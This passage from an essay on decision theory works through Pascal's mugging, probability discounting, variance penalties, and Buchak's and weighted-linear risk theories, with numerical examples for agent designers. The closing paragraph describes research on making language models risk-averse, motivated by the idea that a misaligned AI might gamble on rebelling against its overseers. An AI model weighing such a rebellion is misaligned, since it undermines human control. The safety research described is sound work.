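Giving up ex ante Pareto might be easier for someone who has already rejected fanaticism. Kowalczyk's two-islands argument relies on a similar principle, and anyone who rejects his conclusion must reject some step in the argument. Kosonen also finds that ignoring small probabilities leads to violations of ex ante Pareto, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that approach to bounding utility.

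The objection is much weaker when only one person's good is at stake. If Alice's own good has a limit, a bounded function can represent it correctly, and there is no one else's well-being to add to hers. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that additional years of life have limited value to the person living them. They are sceptical of this view, but they find such a limit more plausible for years of one's own life than for other goods. If the view is right, Bostrom's Pascal has a good reason to keep his wallet, because most of the happy days the mugger offers would add little value to his life. In Kosonen's version, the mugger promises to help quadrillions of orphans instead. Pascal can't refuse that offer on the same grounds, because each orphan would be receiving help for the first time.

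## Ignoring very small probabilities

If a designer wants every life to count equally, with no ceiling, and wants the agent to believe whatever its evidence supports, the designer can still change how the agent uses its probabilities. The agent still assigns the stranger's story a probability of 10^-20 but ignores that probability when it decides. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and philosophers now call it Nicolausian discounting. In the examples below, utility equals payoff, so any resistance to the stranger comes from the discounting.

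### Treating improbable outcomes as impossible

Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that an agent may treat outcomes below some probability threshold as impossible, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that it must. In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, and then maximises expected utility. In the running example, only the loss of 1 unit remains, so the agent refuses the offer however large the promised payoff is.

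In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within 24 hours, which he thought reasonable people ignore. In 1785, Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying in a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton sets a far lower threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to ignore the chance that a fair coin will land tails some 50 times in a row.

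All three thresholds are high enough to rule out the running example, but Buffon's is too high for everyday use, since an agent that adopted it would pay nothing to remove a 1 in 20,000 risk of a house fire. His evidence is also weaker than it looks. People may put the risk of dying today out of their minds because they can do little about it, and many of them would still pay for a cheap pill that removed it. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold. Kosonen finds this reasonable for someone's private preferences, but less reasonable for judging which option is morally better.

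A worse problem for the simple rule is that its verdicts depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten years of happy life with probability 1/2, which is far above any sensible threshold. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent that lists these ways separately will ignore them all and see no value in the offer. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that theories which ignore improbable states can't escape this dependence on how possibilities are divided.

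The agent could group outcomes that it regards as equally good. This helps in many cases, but not when every outcome has a slightly different value. Kosonen's example is a dart thrown at a board on which each point is worth a different amount. The probability of hitting any exact point may be zero, so any threshold above zero would exclude every outcome.

The simple rule also fails the dominance requirement. If a free ticket offers a million dollars at a probability below the threshold, the agent is indifferent between taking it and leaving it. An obvious repair is to let the ignored outcomes break ties, so that the agent takes the ticket. Kosonen shows that this is not enough. She compares two bets, with an unrealistically high threshold of 0.03 to keep the numbers simple:

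| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is at least as good as A in every column and better in one. But $100 has a total probability of 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B, so the agent deletes it from both bets. A then has a 0.50 chance of $10 out of the remaining 0.99, which is worth about $5.05, while B has a 0.49 chance of $10 out of the remaining 0.98, which is worth exactly $5. Because these values differ, no tie-breaking rule applies, and the agent chooses A, the worse bet.

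The agent could instead ignore improbable states of the world, which are whole columns of the table. It would then ignore the two middle columns, find the bets equal and use the tie-breaker to choose B. This creates a different problem, which Kosonen illustrates with a machine that draws a number from 1 to 100. Option X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2. Option Y always pays $10. Option Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 on anything else. The threshold is 0.02, and the agent treats two numbers as the same state if each option it is comparing pays the same on both.

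- Between X and Y, it matters only whether the number is 1 or 2. That has a probability of 0.02, which is not below the threshold, so X is worth $20 and beats Y.
- Between Y and Z, the number 1 is a state by itself, with a probability of 0.01. The agent ignores it, so Y beats Z by $10 to $1.
- Between Z and X, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because Z pays differently on them. The agent ignores both, so Z beats X by $1 to nothing.

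The preferences form a cycle, which breaks the fourth requirement. If the agent divides up the states by looking at all three options together, it ignores both states 1 and 2 and ranks Y first. But it prefers X to Y when those are the only options, so adding Z reverses that preference even though the agent doesn't want to choose Z.

### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas avoid these difficulties by ignoring extreme payoffs rather than improbable descriptions of what might happen. Their rule is tail discounting. With a threshold of ε, it works as follows:

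1. Arrange the possible payoffs of an option from worst to best.
2. Remove a total probability of ε from the bottom and another ε from the top. If a cut falls in the middle of a payoff's probability, remove only part of it.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2ε, so that they add up to 1, and calculate the expected payoff.
4. Choose the option with the highest result. If there is a tie, compare the parts removed in step 2.

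Describing the outcomes in more detail now changes nothing, because the cuts depend only on how good the outcomes are and how likely better or worse ones are. The ten happy years keep nearly all their value however many versions of them the agent lists. The dart is not a problem either, since the rule ignores only the small fractions of the board with the best and worst outcomes.

Tail discounting also gives the right answer for Kosonen's bets. With a threshold of 0.03, the top cut removes all of the $100 payoffs and part of the $10 payoffs. Each bet is then left with a 0.48 chance of $10 and a 0.46 chance of nothing, so they tie, and B wins the tie because its removed part is better. This result depends on splitting payoffs at the cut, since if the rule removed only whole payoffs, A would again be valued at $5.05 and B at $5.

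In the running example, the agent gets 0 if it refuses. If it accepts, it almost certainly loses 1 unit, but it has a 10^-20 probability of gaining 10^30 units. With a threshold of 1/1,000, the top cut removes the entire chance of winning and a little of the chance of losing. This leaves a certain loss of 1 unit, so the agent refuses, whatever the stranger promises.

In the St Petersburg game, with its prizes of 2, 4, 8, ... units, the probability of winning 2,048 units or more is 1/1,024, just below 1/1,000. The top cut therefore removes all of those prizes and a small part of the probability of winning 1,024. Before the cuts, the ten prizes from 2 to 1,024 each contributed 1 unit to the expected payoff. After both cuts and the division by 0.998, the game is worth about 9.99 units. With Monton's much lower threshold, it is worth roughly 50. Because its value is now finite, the game is no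 longer better than every prize it can pay.

The rule's drawback is how it treats probabilities close to the threshold. A payoff with a probability just below ε can only break ties, while one just above ε has some weight beyond that. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of creating 10^80 lives with a probability one trillionth of a per cent below the threshold. Under tail discounting, this is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a per cent higher. For harms, the agent would prefer a risk of 10^80 deaths just below the threshold to a risk of one death just above it. Beckstead and Thomas do not think anyone could defend that preference. Bounded utility is also timid, but it doesn't change suddenly at a particular probability.

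A tail discounter has almost no protection above the threshold, so a swindler only needs to make his story slightly more probable than that. With a threshold of 10^-16, a story with a probability of 2 × 10^-16 counts as if its probability were about 10^-16, because the top cut removes half of it. A promise of 10^30 units is then worth 10^14 units, and the swindler can increase that without limit by promising more. An agent with bounded utility would pay almost nothing here, because there is a maximum it will pay at any given probability. Beckstead and Thomas note that the rule could phase in smoothly around ε, but say that this would not affect their arguments. A swindler can exploit any positive weight on a probability by promising a large enough payoff.

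### Discounting the difference an action makes

Tail discounting can also fail when the enormous payoff might arrive anyway. Barrett considers a donor who can save 1,000 lives for certain through a charity, or fund research with a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. With any threshold above 10^-18, the rule removes the research's only success and chooses the charity. But suppose there is also a 0.01 chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever the donor does:

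| Probability | 0.99 − 10^-18 | 10^-18 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity alone | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |
| Research alone | 0 | 10^27 lives | 0 |
| Charity, with the 0.01 chance | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 10^27 + 1,000 lives |
| Research, with the 0.01 chance | 0 | 10^27 lives | 10^27 lives |

The probability of at least 10^27 lives is now slightly above 0.01 if the donor funds the research, which is far above any sensible threshold. If the threshold is 10^-15, the top cut removes the same small amount of probability from both options, and the research keeps its advantage of 10^-18 × 10^27, or a billion expected lives. A donor who follows the rule therefore funds the research. Similarly, an agent that already had a 1% chance of receiving 10^30 units from elsewhere would accept the stranger's offer in the running example.

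Barrett prefers difference-making discounting. The *baseline* is what would happen regardless of the agent's choice. For each state of the world, the agent subtracts the baseline outcome from the option's outcome, then applies tail discounting to these differences instead of to the total outcomes. The charity makes a difference of 1,000 lives in every column, whether or not the 0.01 chance exists. The research makes a difference only in the column with a probability of 10^-18, which the rule cuts off. The donor therefore chooses the charity in both versions.

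This matches the usual reason for refusing such offers, which is that paying will almost certainly achieve nothing. It also meets the sixth requirement in this example, because the donor's choice does not depend on lives that the donor can't affect. But the rule needs a baseline, and the right baseline is not obvious when an agent makes several choices in a row.

Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise form of Nicolausian discounting faces a dilemma. It either gives verdicts much like those of a fanatical rule, or produces preferences that run in a circle. Letting the threshold vary with the context leads back to one problem or the other. Tail discounting gives the fanatical kind of verdict when it chooses Barrett's research. Difference-making discounting avoids that verdict, but Barrett shows, following Cibinel, how it can produce a cycle. He uses three options and an implausibly high threshold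 of 0.05:

| State of the world | Cold pays | Medium pays | Hot pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (probability 0.9) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $1,000,100 |
| Second (probability 0.05) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $100 |
| Third (probability 0.05) | $1,000,000 | $50 | $100 |

Suppose the agent has Cold. Switching to Medium gains $50 with probability 0.95 and loses nearly a million dollars with probability 0.05. The bottom cut removes the loss, so the agent switches. With Medium as the new baseline, switching to Hot also gains $50 with probability 0.95 and loses nearly a million dollars with probability 0.05, so the agent switches again. Switching from Hot back to Cold loses $100 with probability 0.9 and gains $999,900 with probability 0.1. The top cut removes only half of the probability of that gain, so the switch is still worth about $55,000 and the agent returns to Cold.

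The agent could avoid this cycle by keeping Cold as its baseline throughout. It would then see Hot as a serious loss and stop at Medium. But as the world changes, a fixed baseline gradually turns the rule back into tail discounting. Suppose that after the designer fixes the baseline, the agent learns of a new 0.01 chance that 10^27 lives will exist anyway. Relative to the old baseline, every option includes that chance, so the agent again counts the research's extra 10^-18 in full.

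When offered the devil's tickets, an agent who uses tail discounting with a threshold of 10^-16 stops after 36,822 trades. An agent who uses difference-making discounting with the same threshold keeps going, because its baseline moves to the current ticket after each trade. Once that ticket has a probability below 10^-16, both the possible loss and the possible gain from another trade are in the tails, so the trade is a tie. The tie-breaker favours the new ticket, which offers ten times as many years. The agent makes all 50,000 trades and would then prefer the first ticket to the last. Barrett notes that a vague threshold does not prevent this kind of cycle.

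Barrett doesn't deny that his preferred rule has this fault, but he replies that fanatical agents behave at least as inconsistently. Whatever prize a St Petersburg game has just paid them, they would rather have an unplayed game that is slightly worse than the first, and they would give up any finite sum to make the swap. This is a good reply to someone who offers fanaticism as the consistent alternative. It helps a designer less, because Barrett also acknowledges that bounding value or utility can avoid such inconsistencies. He rejects bounds because they give implausible answers when large payoffs are likely, so his case for discounting depends on those answers being worse than the cycles.

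### Ignoring what is far-fetched

Kaczmarek would let an agent ignore outlandish possibilities but not merely improbable ones, so he needs a way to tell them apart. He starts with a possibility's distance from the agent's model of the world, which is the agent's best understanding of the laws of nature, history and its own situation. A possibility is more distant the more that model would have to change to accommodate it. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin are improbable but not distant, because nothing in the model would have to change.

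Changes to the laws of nature count the most toward a possibility's distance. If invisible goblins pulled objects to the ground, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but the agent would be wrong about something fundamental. Kaczmarek also regards it as outlandish that the agent is a brain in a vat, because it would then be wrong about nearly everything in its own life, even if it were right about physics. His first proposal is that an agent may ignore any possibility beyond a certain distance.

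The proposal has a problem when the agent is unsure which model is correct. Kaczmarek suggests using an expected distance, which is the average of an event's distances under the different models, weighted by the agent's probability for each model. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival theories of quantum gravity. If an event has a distance of 1 under string theory and 100 under loop quantum gravity, its expected distance is 50.5. The agent might consider that far enough to ignore. But if the event is the destruction of the world by a device in someone's garage, the agent would be ignoring an even chance of catastrophe.

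He also constructs a case with three models and three possible events, in which the agent may ignore anything with an expected distance above 100:

| Event | Model 1 (probability 0.49) | Model 2 (0.49) | Model 3 (0.02) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Third | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

The agent may ignore the first and third events and act as if the second were certain. But the second event is a compromise between the two leading models that neither of them supports, and it fits naturally only with a model that the agent considers 98% likely to be false.

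Kaczmarek therefore brings probability back into the definition. An outcome is *outlandish* if it occurs only in models that the agent barely believes and those models together have a tiny probability. An agent may ignore outlandish outcomes and apply expected value to the rest. The garage device is no longer negligible, because one of the two leading theories allows it. The mugger's spell is negligible, but the warlord's snow is not, because ordinary weather models allow it.

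The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed a similar rule for *de minimis* risks, those too small to be worth considering. According to Kaczmarek, Smith's rule also concerns something like far-fetchedness rather than probability. The two rules seem to differ on the warlord's offer, since Kaczmarek reads Smith as allowing an agent to ignore the chance of saving the children. Kaczmarek also suspects that his own rule works better when an agent is unsure what counts as normal.

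A designer can specify Kaczmarek's rule fairly exactly. The agent needs a list of models, a probability for each, and a cut-off. For every outcome, it adds up the probabilities of the models in which that outcome can happen, and ignores the outcome if the total is below the cut-off. Suppose all models that contain magic have a combined probability of one in a billion, and the cut-off is one in a million. The agent then ignores the mugger's promise of magic, however large the payoff, but can still consider a lottery with odds of one in a trillion. This is an advantage over tail discounting, which would also rule out the lottery at a threshold of one in a million.

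It is difficult to decide which outcomes a model allows. If an ordinary physical theory gives even a 10^-40 chance that some freak accident will produce the promised result, then that result occurs in a model the agent believes, so it is not outlandish. Kaczmarek avoids this by treating models as hypotheses without exceptions, which rule out miracles. A designer would have to put every theory into that form, including theories about probabilities, and distinguish rare events from miracles.

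The cut-off also affects honest science. Suppose an agent gave a new theory of dark energy a probability of one in ten million, and this was below its cut-off. The agent would ignore any outcome that depended on the theory being true, so it would not pay even a small amount to test it, however valuable the discovery might be. A lower cut-off would allow more research into unlikely theories, but it would also let through more of the stranger's claims.

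Kaczmarek expects any promise to become outlandish once it is large enough, because an agent's understanding of the world limits what any one person could do. That limit may be very high. If ordinary physics allows a future with 10^80 centuries of life, as Yudkowsky supposes, a mugger can promise a great deal without mentioning magic. The rule also only permits an agent to ignore fantastic possibilities, since Kaczmarek doesn't object to someone taking the chance. A designer would have to make the rule compulsory to meet the first requirement.

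### Deriving the threshold from the agent's situation

Two further proposals keep the probability threshold but try to make it less arbitrary. Sotala's post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* bases the threshold on how many similar choices a person faces in a lifetime. Expected value is a good guide to a repeated gamble because the average result tends towards it. But if someone accepted one deal a second for 60 years, each with a 10^-21 chance of paying off, the probability that none of the roughly 1.9 billion deals paid off would still be 0.999999999998. Sotala suggests ignoring a probability if a lifetime of such deals would produce fewer than one payoff on average. At one deal a second, that gives a threshold of about 5 × 10^-10.

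This gives a reason for refusing the stranger, but the same test would rule out sensible precautions. Most people can expect fewer than one serious house fire in a lifetime, so if they followed the test they would not buy a smoke alarm. Sotala admits that a threshold of 1 is probably too high, because people using it would not wear seat belts, and has no principled way to choose a lower number. Grouping similar risks into one policy might help, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests for seat belts, but the threshold would then depend on which risks belong together. One commenter also objected to the sudden change at the threshold. If a terrible event happened on average every 80.01 years, someone with an 80-year life would ignore it, but if it happened every 79.99 years, preventing it could take over their life.

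Razdan's unreviewed preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes that autonomous AI systems ignore any hypothesis less probable than a serious failure of their own reasoning or perception. Engineers could estimate the probability of such a failure from the failure rates of a system's components, and Razdan suggests that it might be 10^-10 or lower. Razdan argues that a malfunction will always explain apparent evidence for a hypothesis below this threshold better than the hypothesis does, so no evidence could make the hypothesis worth considering.

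The preprint's argument works only when a malfunction would make the evidence about as likely as the hypothesis does. Suppose a machine picks a random 12-digit number and shows it to the system. Before looking, the system gives that number a probability of 10^-12, a hundredth of its chance of malfunctioning. It should still believe what it reads, because a malfunction would be very unlikely to produce exactly those digits.

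The threshold also falls as a system becomes more reliable, which is awkward because the system then has to take smaller probabilities seriously. Razdan suggests that a group of systems could safely consider lower probabilities than a single system, since a majority is unlikely to fail at the same time. If each system fails independently with probability 10^-10, the probability that at least three out of five fail together is about 10^-29. A committee of five that used this as its threshold would no longer ignore a probability of 10^-20, so it would accept the offer in the running example unless its utility was also bounded or the designer had set a higher threshold.

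## Penalising variance and other ways to weigh risk

Nearly all of the expected payoff in the stranger's offer comes from one outcome that almost certainly won't happen. A designer could keep the agent's probabilities and payoffs unchanged but lower an option's score for being this risky. Investors have long compared portfolios similarly, by their average return and by how widely the returns vary. In the examples below, utility again equals payoff unless stated otherwise.

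### A penalty on variance

The *variance* of a prospect is the average squared distance between its possible payoffs and their mean. The simplest rule that penalises variance scores each option as its mean payoff minus L times its variance, where L is a positive number the designer chooses. A larger L makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket that pays N units with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its mean is pN and its variance is p(1 − p)N^2, so its score is

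pN − L × p(1 − p)N^2 = pN × (1 − L(1 − p)N).

Having no ticket scores 0, so the agent refuses the ticket once N exceeds 1/(L(1 − p)). The score starts falling once N passes half that value. It never rises above p/(4L(1 − p)), which is the most the agent would pay for any prize at that probability. With L = 0.01 and a probability of 10^-20, the agent would pay at most 2.5 × 10^-19 units. It refuses the running example and any larger prize at the same probability.

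Penalising variance can make an agent refuse a free ticket that can't leave it worse off, which breaks the dominance requirement. With L = 0.01, a free 1% chance of 1,000 units has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900, so it scores 10 − 99 = −89, compared with 0 for no ticket, and the agent turns it down. The fault also appears at high probabilities. If the patient with the devil's tickets used this rule, with payoffs measured in years, he would make four trades and refuse the fifth. He would also rank the fifth ticket, a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years of happy life, below dying that night with no ticket.

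A swindler can make money from an agent that penalises variance. He gives the agent a free 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units, which lowers its score by about 10^38, then charges a fee to take the chance back. The agent would pay up to 10^38 units if it had them. If it isn't willing to pay enough, he can lower its score further by increasing the promised payoff.

Any L above 10^-30 makes the agent refuse the running example, but lowering L only raises the payoff above which the agent refuses free tickets. With L = 10^-12, it still turns down a free 1% chance of anything much over a trillion units.

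The rule also makes threats more effective. Suppose the stranger has a 10^-20 chance of destroying N units unless the agent pays him 1. An agent that maximised expected payoff would pay only if N exceeded 10^20. With L = 0.01, the variance penalty alone makes paying worthwhile once N exceeds about 10^11, and larger threats give the agent more reason to pay.

Penalising variance works well when the possible results follow a bell curve. An agent with exponential utility and scale k values such a gamble at its mean minus its variance divided by 2k, so the variance rule with L = 1/(2k) ranks these gambles exactly as exponential utility does. Long shots don't follow a bell curve, and the two methods can value them very differently. With L = 0.01, and so k = 50, the exponential agent values a 1% chance of 1,000 units at about half a unit, while the variance rule values it at −89. The designer would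 do better to use the exponential function directly.

### Penalising the standard deviation

Variance grows with the square of the payoff, which is why the penalty eventually overwhelms any prize. The *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, grows only in proportion to the payoff. If the score is the mean minus L times the standard deviation, the free ticket scores

pN − L × N × √(p(1 − p)).

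N multiplies both terms, so it can't affect whether the score is positive or negative. The score is negative whenever

p < L^2 / (1 + L^2).

This is a probability threshold in another form. With L = 0.01, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000, which happens to be Buffon's figure. With L = 10^-8, it is about 10^-16, and the agent refuses the offer in the running example no matter how much the stranger promises.

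Penalising the standard deviation works worse than tail discounting for probabilities below the threshold. An agent that does so would pay to get rid of a free ticket, which a tail discounter would accept as a tie-breaker. Above the threshold, both agents are equally exposed to promises of larger payoffs.

One could object that the penalty falls on the wrong thing, because nobody minds a payoff that turns out better than the mean. The *lower semideviation* counts only shortfalls. It is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with a result above the mean counting as no shortfall. The ticket's only shortfall is pN, and it occurs with probability 1 − p, so the score is

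pN × (1 − L × √(1 − p)).

If L is 1 or less, the agent never refuses a free ticket, which is an improvement, but it no longer resists large promises. At L = 1 and small p, the score is close to p^2 × N/2. The running example is then worth about 5 × 10^-11 units, so the agent keeps its 1 unit, but it pays once the promise exceeds 2 × 10^40. At L = 0.5, it accepts the running example as it stands. If L is greater than 1, the agent again refuses free tickets below some threshold.

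This happens with any rule whose score doubles when every payoff doubles. Such a rule values a chance p of N units at N multiplied by some number that depends only on p. If that number is positive, the agent will pay any price for a ticket with a large enough promised payoff. If it is negative, the agent refuses free tickets, and if it is zero, the agent is indifferent to them. Changing how the penalty measures spread therefore can't solve the problem. The rule has to treat large payoffs differently from small ones, or accept indifference at low probabilities and add a tie-breaker.

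### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the best-known theory of risk attitudes outside expected-utility theory. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) describes three components of rational decision-making: utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. An agent that maximises expected utility can be cautious only through its utility function, by valuing each extra unit of a good less than the one before. Buchak's agent may value every unit equally and still care about how a gamble spreads its payoffs across good and bad outcomes.

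The formula starts from a different way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the blog M-Phi, sets out. Arrange the possible utilities from worst to best as u1, u2, and so on up to uk. The agent is sure of at least u1. It gets the improvement from u1 to u2 if the result is the second-worst or better, the improvement from u2 to u3 if the result is the third-worst or better, and so on. Expected utility is therefore

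u1 + P(at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + … + P(at least uk) × (uk − u(k−1)).

Buchak replaces each probability P in this sum with r(P), where the *risk function* r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(P) = P^2, which gives unlikely improvements less weight than expected utility does.

Suppose a rescue plan saves 9 or 11 people with equal probability. Its expected value is 9 + 1/2 × 2 = 10. With r(P) = P^2, its value is 9 + 1/4 × 2 = 9.5, so the agent would rather save 10 people for certain, even though it values the eleventh life as much as the tenth.

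In the running example, the worst outcome is losing 1 unit, and the only improvement is 10^30 units with probability 10^-20. With r(P) = P^2, the offer is worth

−1 + (10^-20)^2 × 10^30 = −1 + 10^-10,

and the agent refuses. It accepts if the stranger promises more than 10^40 units. Beckstead and Thomas explain why no other risk function would prevent this. A chance p of a payoff y has a value of r(p) × u(y), and r(p) is above zero whenever p is, so the value grows without limit unless utility has a ceiling. The agent is still fanatical, though it is more expensive to mug. A bound on utility would stop the mugger, but in Buchak's theory that bound would most naturally mean that outcomes themselves have limited value, because the risk function already expresses the agent's caution.

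A steeper risk function forces the stranger to promise more, but it also makes the agent neglect ordinary small chances of a gain. If r(P) = e^(1 − 1/P), then at a probability of 10^-20 the stranger has to promise about e^(10^20) units, which he can easily do with Knuth's up-arrow notation. The same agent values a 1% chance of N units at about 10^-43 × N, so it ignores nearly every ordinary precaution against missing out on something good.

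Raising P to a power leads to a similar conflict much sooner. An agent should probably accept a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units for a price of 1 unit, which requires an exponent below 1.5, but refusing the running example requires an exponent above 1.5. A designer could draw a curve that stays close to P for probabilities above one in a billion and then drops sharply, but this amounts to choosing a threshold by hand, and the agent would still accept if the promised payoff were large enough.

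The St Petersburg game shows the same pattern. With r(P) = P^2, the game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on is worth 3 units, which seems reasonable. If the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, each further flip adds 3 units, so the total is infinite again.

The squared function treats threats differently from promises. If the agent faces a small probability p of losing N units, it avoids the loss with probability 1 − p, and r(1 − p) is about 1 − 2p, so the threat counts for about twice its expected size. This is sensible for ordinary insurance. The agent would pay about 4 units for a smoke alarm that removed a one-in-10,000 risk of losing 20,000, where an expected-payoff maximiser would pay 2. But it also lets a mugger get the same result by threatening about half as large a loss.

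Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak's formal theory requires r to keep rising, but that in some discussions she allows it to stay level, so r(p) could be zero for small p. She suggests this for the St Petersburg game without endorsing it. An agent with r(p) = 0 up to 10^-16 refuses the stranger whatever he promises, but it is also indifferent to a free ticket whose chance of winning is below that threshold. Tail discounting avoids this indifference. Beckstead and Thomas formulate it as an extreme version of Buchak's theory, with a risk function that is infinitesimally close to 0 up to the threshold ε, infinitesimally close to 1 from 1 − ε upwards, and a straight line in between.

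The theory has attractions unrelated to mugging. A review of Buchak's book, *Risk and Rationality*, describes her *representation theorem*, a proof that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it had one particular probability function, one particular risk function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit. So a designer who knew enough of a client's preferences could work out how much of the client's caution comes from each function. Pettigrew (2015) argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Even if he is right, it makes no difference to the mugging, because an orthodox agent with the preferences produced by r(P) = P^2 would also pay for a promise of more than 10^40 units.

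The same limit applies when the agent is unsure about morality. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) discusses risk-weighting in connection with rules that maximise expected value across moral theories. An improbable theory can dominate these rules if it implies high enough stakes. If the agent could compare stakes between theories and squared its probabilities, a theory with a probability of 10^-20 would need stakes above 10^40 units to outweigh a sure unit, but nothing prevents a theory from implying stakes that large.

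### Letting the payoff change the weight

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object to Buchak's theory on other grounds. They defend a principle called Betweenness, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to letting chance choose between them. With r(P) = P^2, the agent is indifferent between a sure 1 unit and an even chance of 4 units or nothing, because 1/4 × 4 = 1. Now let a coin decide which of the two it gets. It ends up with 4 units with probability 1/4, 1 unit with probability 1/2, and nothing with probability 1/4. The value of this is

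(3/4)^2 × 1 + (1/4)^2 × 3 = 0.75.

The agent would give up to a quarter of a unit to avoid having a coin flip decide between options that it ranks equally. This is odd, and a designer might worry that someone could exploit this preference to take that quarter of a unit from the agent.

Williamson and Bottomley also complain that neither expected-utility theory nor Buchak's theory lets an agent's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. Buchak's agent discounts an even chance of winning in the same way whether the prize is loose change or millions of dollars, once both are measured in utility. They favour *weighted-linear utility theory*, for which they offer a new interpretation. In its standard form, every payoff x has a utility u(x) and a positive weight w(x), and the value of a prospect is

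V = (sum of p × w(x) × u(x)) / (sum of p × w(x)).

This is a weighted average of utilities. If two options have the same average, any mixture of them has that average too, so the theory satisfies Betweenness. If w is the same for every payoff, V is ordinary expected utility.

Take u(x) = x and w(x) = 1/(1 + x), for payoffs of zero or more. Larger payoffs have smaller weights. A chance p of N units is worth

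pN / (1 + (1 − p)N),

which rises with N but never passes p/(1 − p). If the agent has 1 unit and the stranger offers a 10^-20 chance of any amount in exchange for it, the chance is worth at most about 10^-20 units and the agent keeps its 1 unit. The attitude to risk also depends on the stakes. An even chance of a hundredth of a unit is worth almost half of that, but an even chance of a million units is worth slightly less than 1 unit.

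The table compares how four rules value a free one-in-a-million chance of N units. Both penalties use L = 0.01, the risk function is P^2, and the weight function is 1/(1 + x).

| Rule | N = 1,000 | N = 10^9 | N = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance penalty | −0.009 | about −10^10 | about −10^22 |
| Mean minus standard-deviation penalty | −0.009 | about −9,000 | about −9 × 10^9 |
| Buchak's theory | 10^-9 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
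| Weighted-linear utility | about 10^-6 | about 10^-6 | about 10^-6 |

Only the weighted-linear rule both accepts the free ticket and limits what it is worth. The limit makes the rule timid. A 0.999 chance of any payoff, however large, is worth less than a sure 1,000 units, because the limit is 0.999/0.001 = 999. Replacing the weight with k/(k + x) raises the limit to k times p/(1 − p), so the designer can choose a larger k to make the rule timid only at larger payoffs. With k = 10^12, for example, the limit for a 0.999 chance rises from 999 units to about 10^15.

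Those limits look familiar, and a little algebra shows why. With weights of 1/(1 + x), the formula simplifies to

V = 1 / (average of 1/(1 + x)) − 1.

Ranking prospects by this number gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of x/(1 + x), which is a bounded utility function. The rule therefore respects dominance for the same reason that bounded utility does, and it has the same difficulties near the ceiling.

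A different weight function, such as w(x) = 1/√(1 + x^2) for payoffs of zero or more, can produce rankings that no utility function reproduces. This one also gives any prize at probability p a value below p/(1 − p), because weight times payoff, x/√(1 + x^2), rises steadily but never reaches 1.

If the product of weight and payoff has no upper limit, the agent will accept an offer that promises a large enough payoff. If the product rises and then falls, as it does when w(x) = 1/(1 + x)^2, larger prizes eventually make a ticket less valuable, and the rule violates dominance as the variance penalty did. To avoid both problems, the product has to keep rising towards a ceiling, so the designer who removed the ceiling from utility has to put one on weighted payoff.

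Losses cause more trouble. The function 1/√(1 + x^2) is also defined for negative payoffs, so a designer might try to use it for threats, but it can make an agent prefer a gamble with a larger possible loss. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of gaining 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 1. The rule values this gamble at about 9.3. If the possible loss is 100 units instead, the value rises to about 9.9, because the larger loss gets so little weight that it hardly affects the average.

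No choice of weights avoids this if utility is unbounded in both directions. Consider raising one payoff from x to a better payoff y in a prospect whose value is V. The change counts as an improvement only if

w(y) × (u(y) − V) > w(x) × (u(x) − V).

The other payoffs in the prospect can make V arbitrarily high or low. The inequality holds only if w(y) ≤ w(x) when V is very high and only if w(y) ≥ w(x) when V is very low, so the two weights must be equal. Since x and y could be any payoffs, the weight function is constant. The rule is then expected utility with an unbounded utility function, which is fanatical. A designer who wants to satisfy dominance and resist both promises and threats must bound utility on at least one side before the weights can help.

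Betweenness may still be a good reason to prefer this theory to Buchak's, but satisfying it does not suggest that an agent will resist muggers, since an agent that maximises expected payoff satisfies it too.

### Measuring the risk attitudes of language models

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models risk-averse. They were following a suggestion by Thornley and MacAskill that a misaligned AI system with a strong aversion to risk would accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Their target was exponential utility with a scale of $100, which means an agent would exchange an even chance of $100 or nothing for a sure $39 but not for a sure $37.

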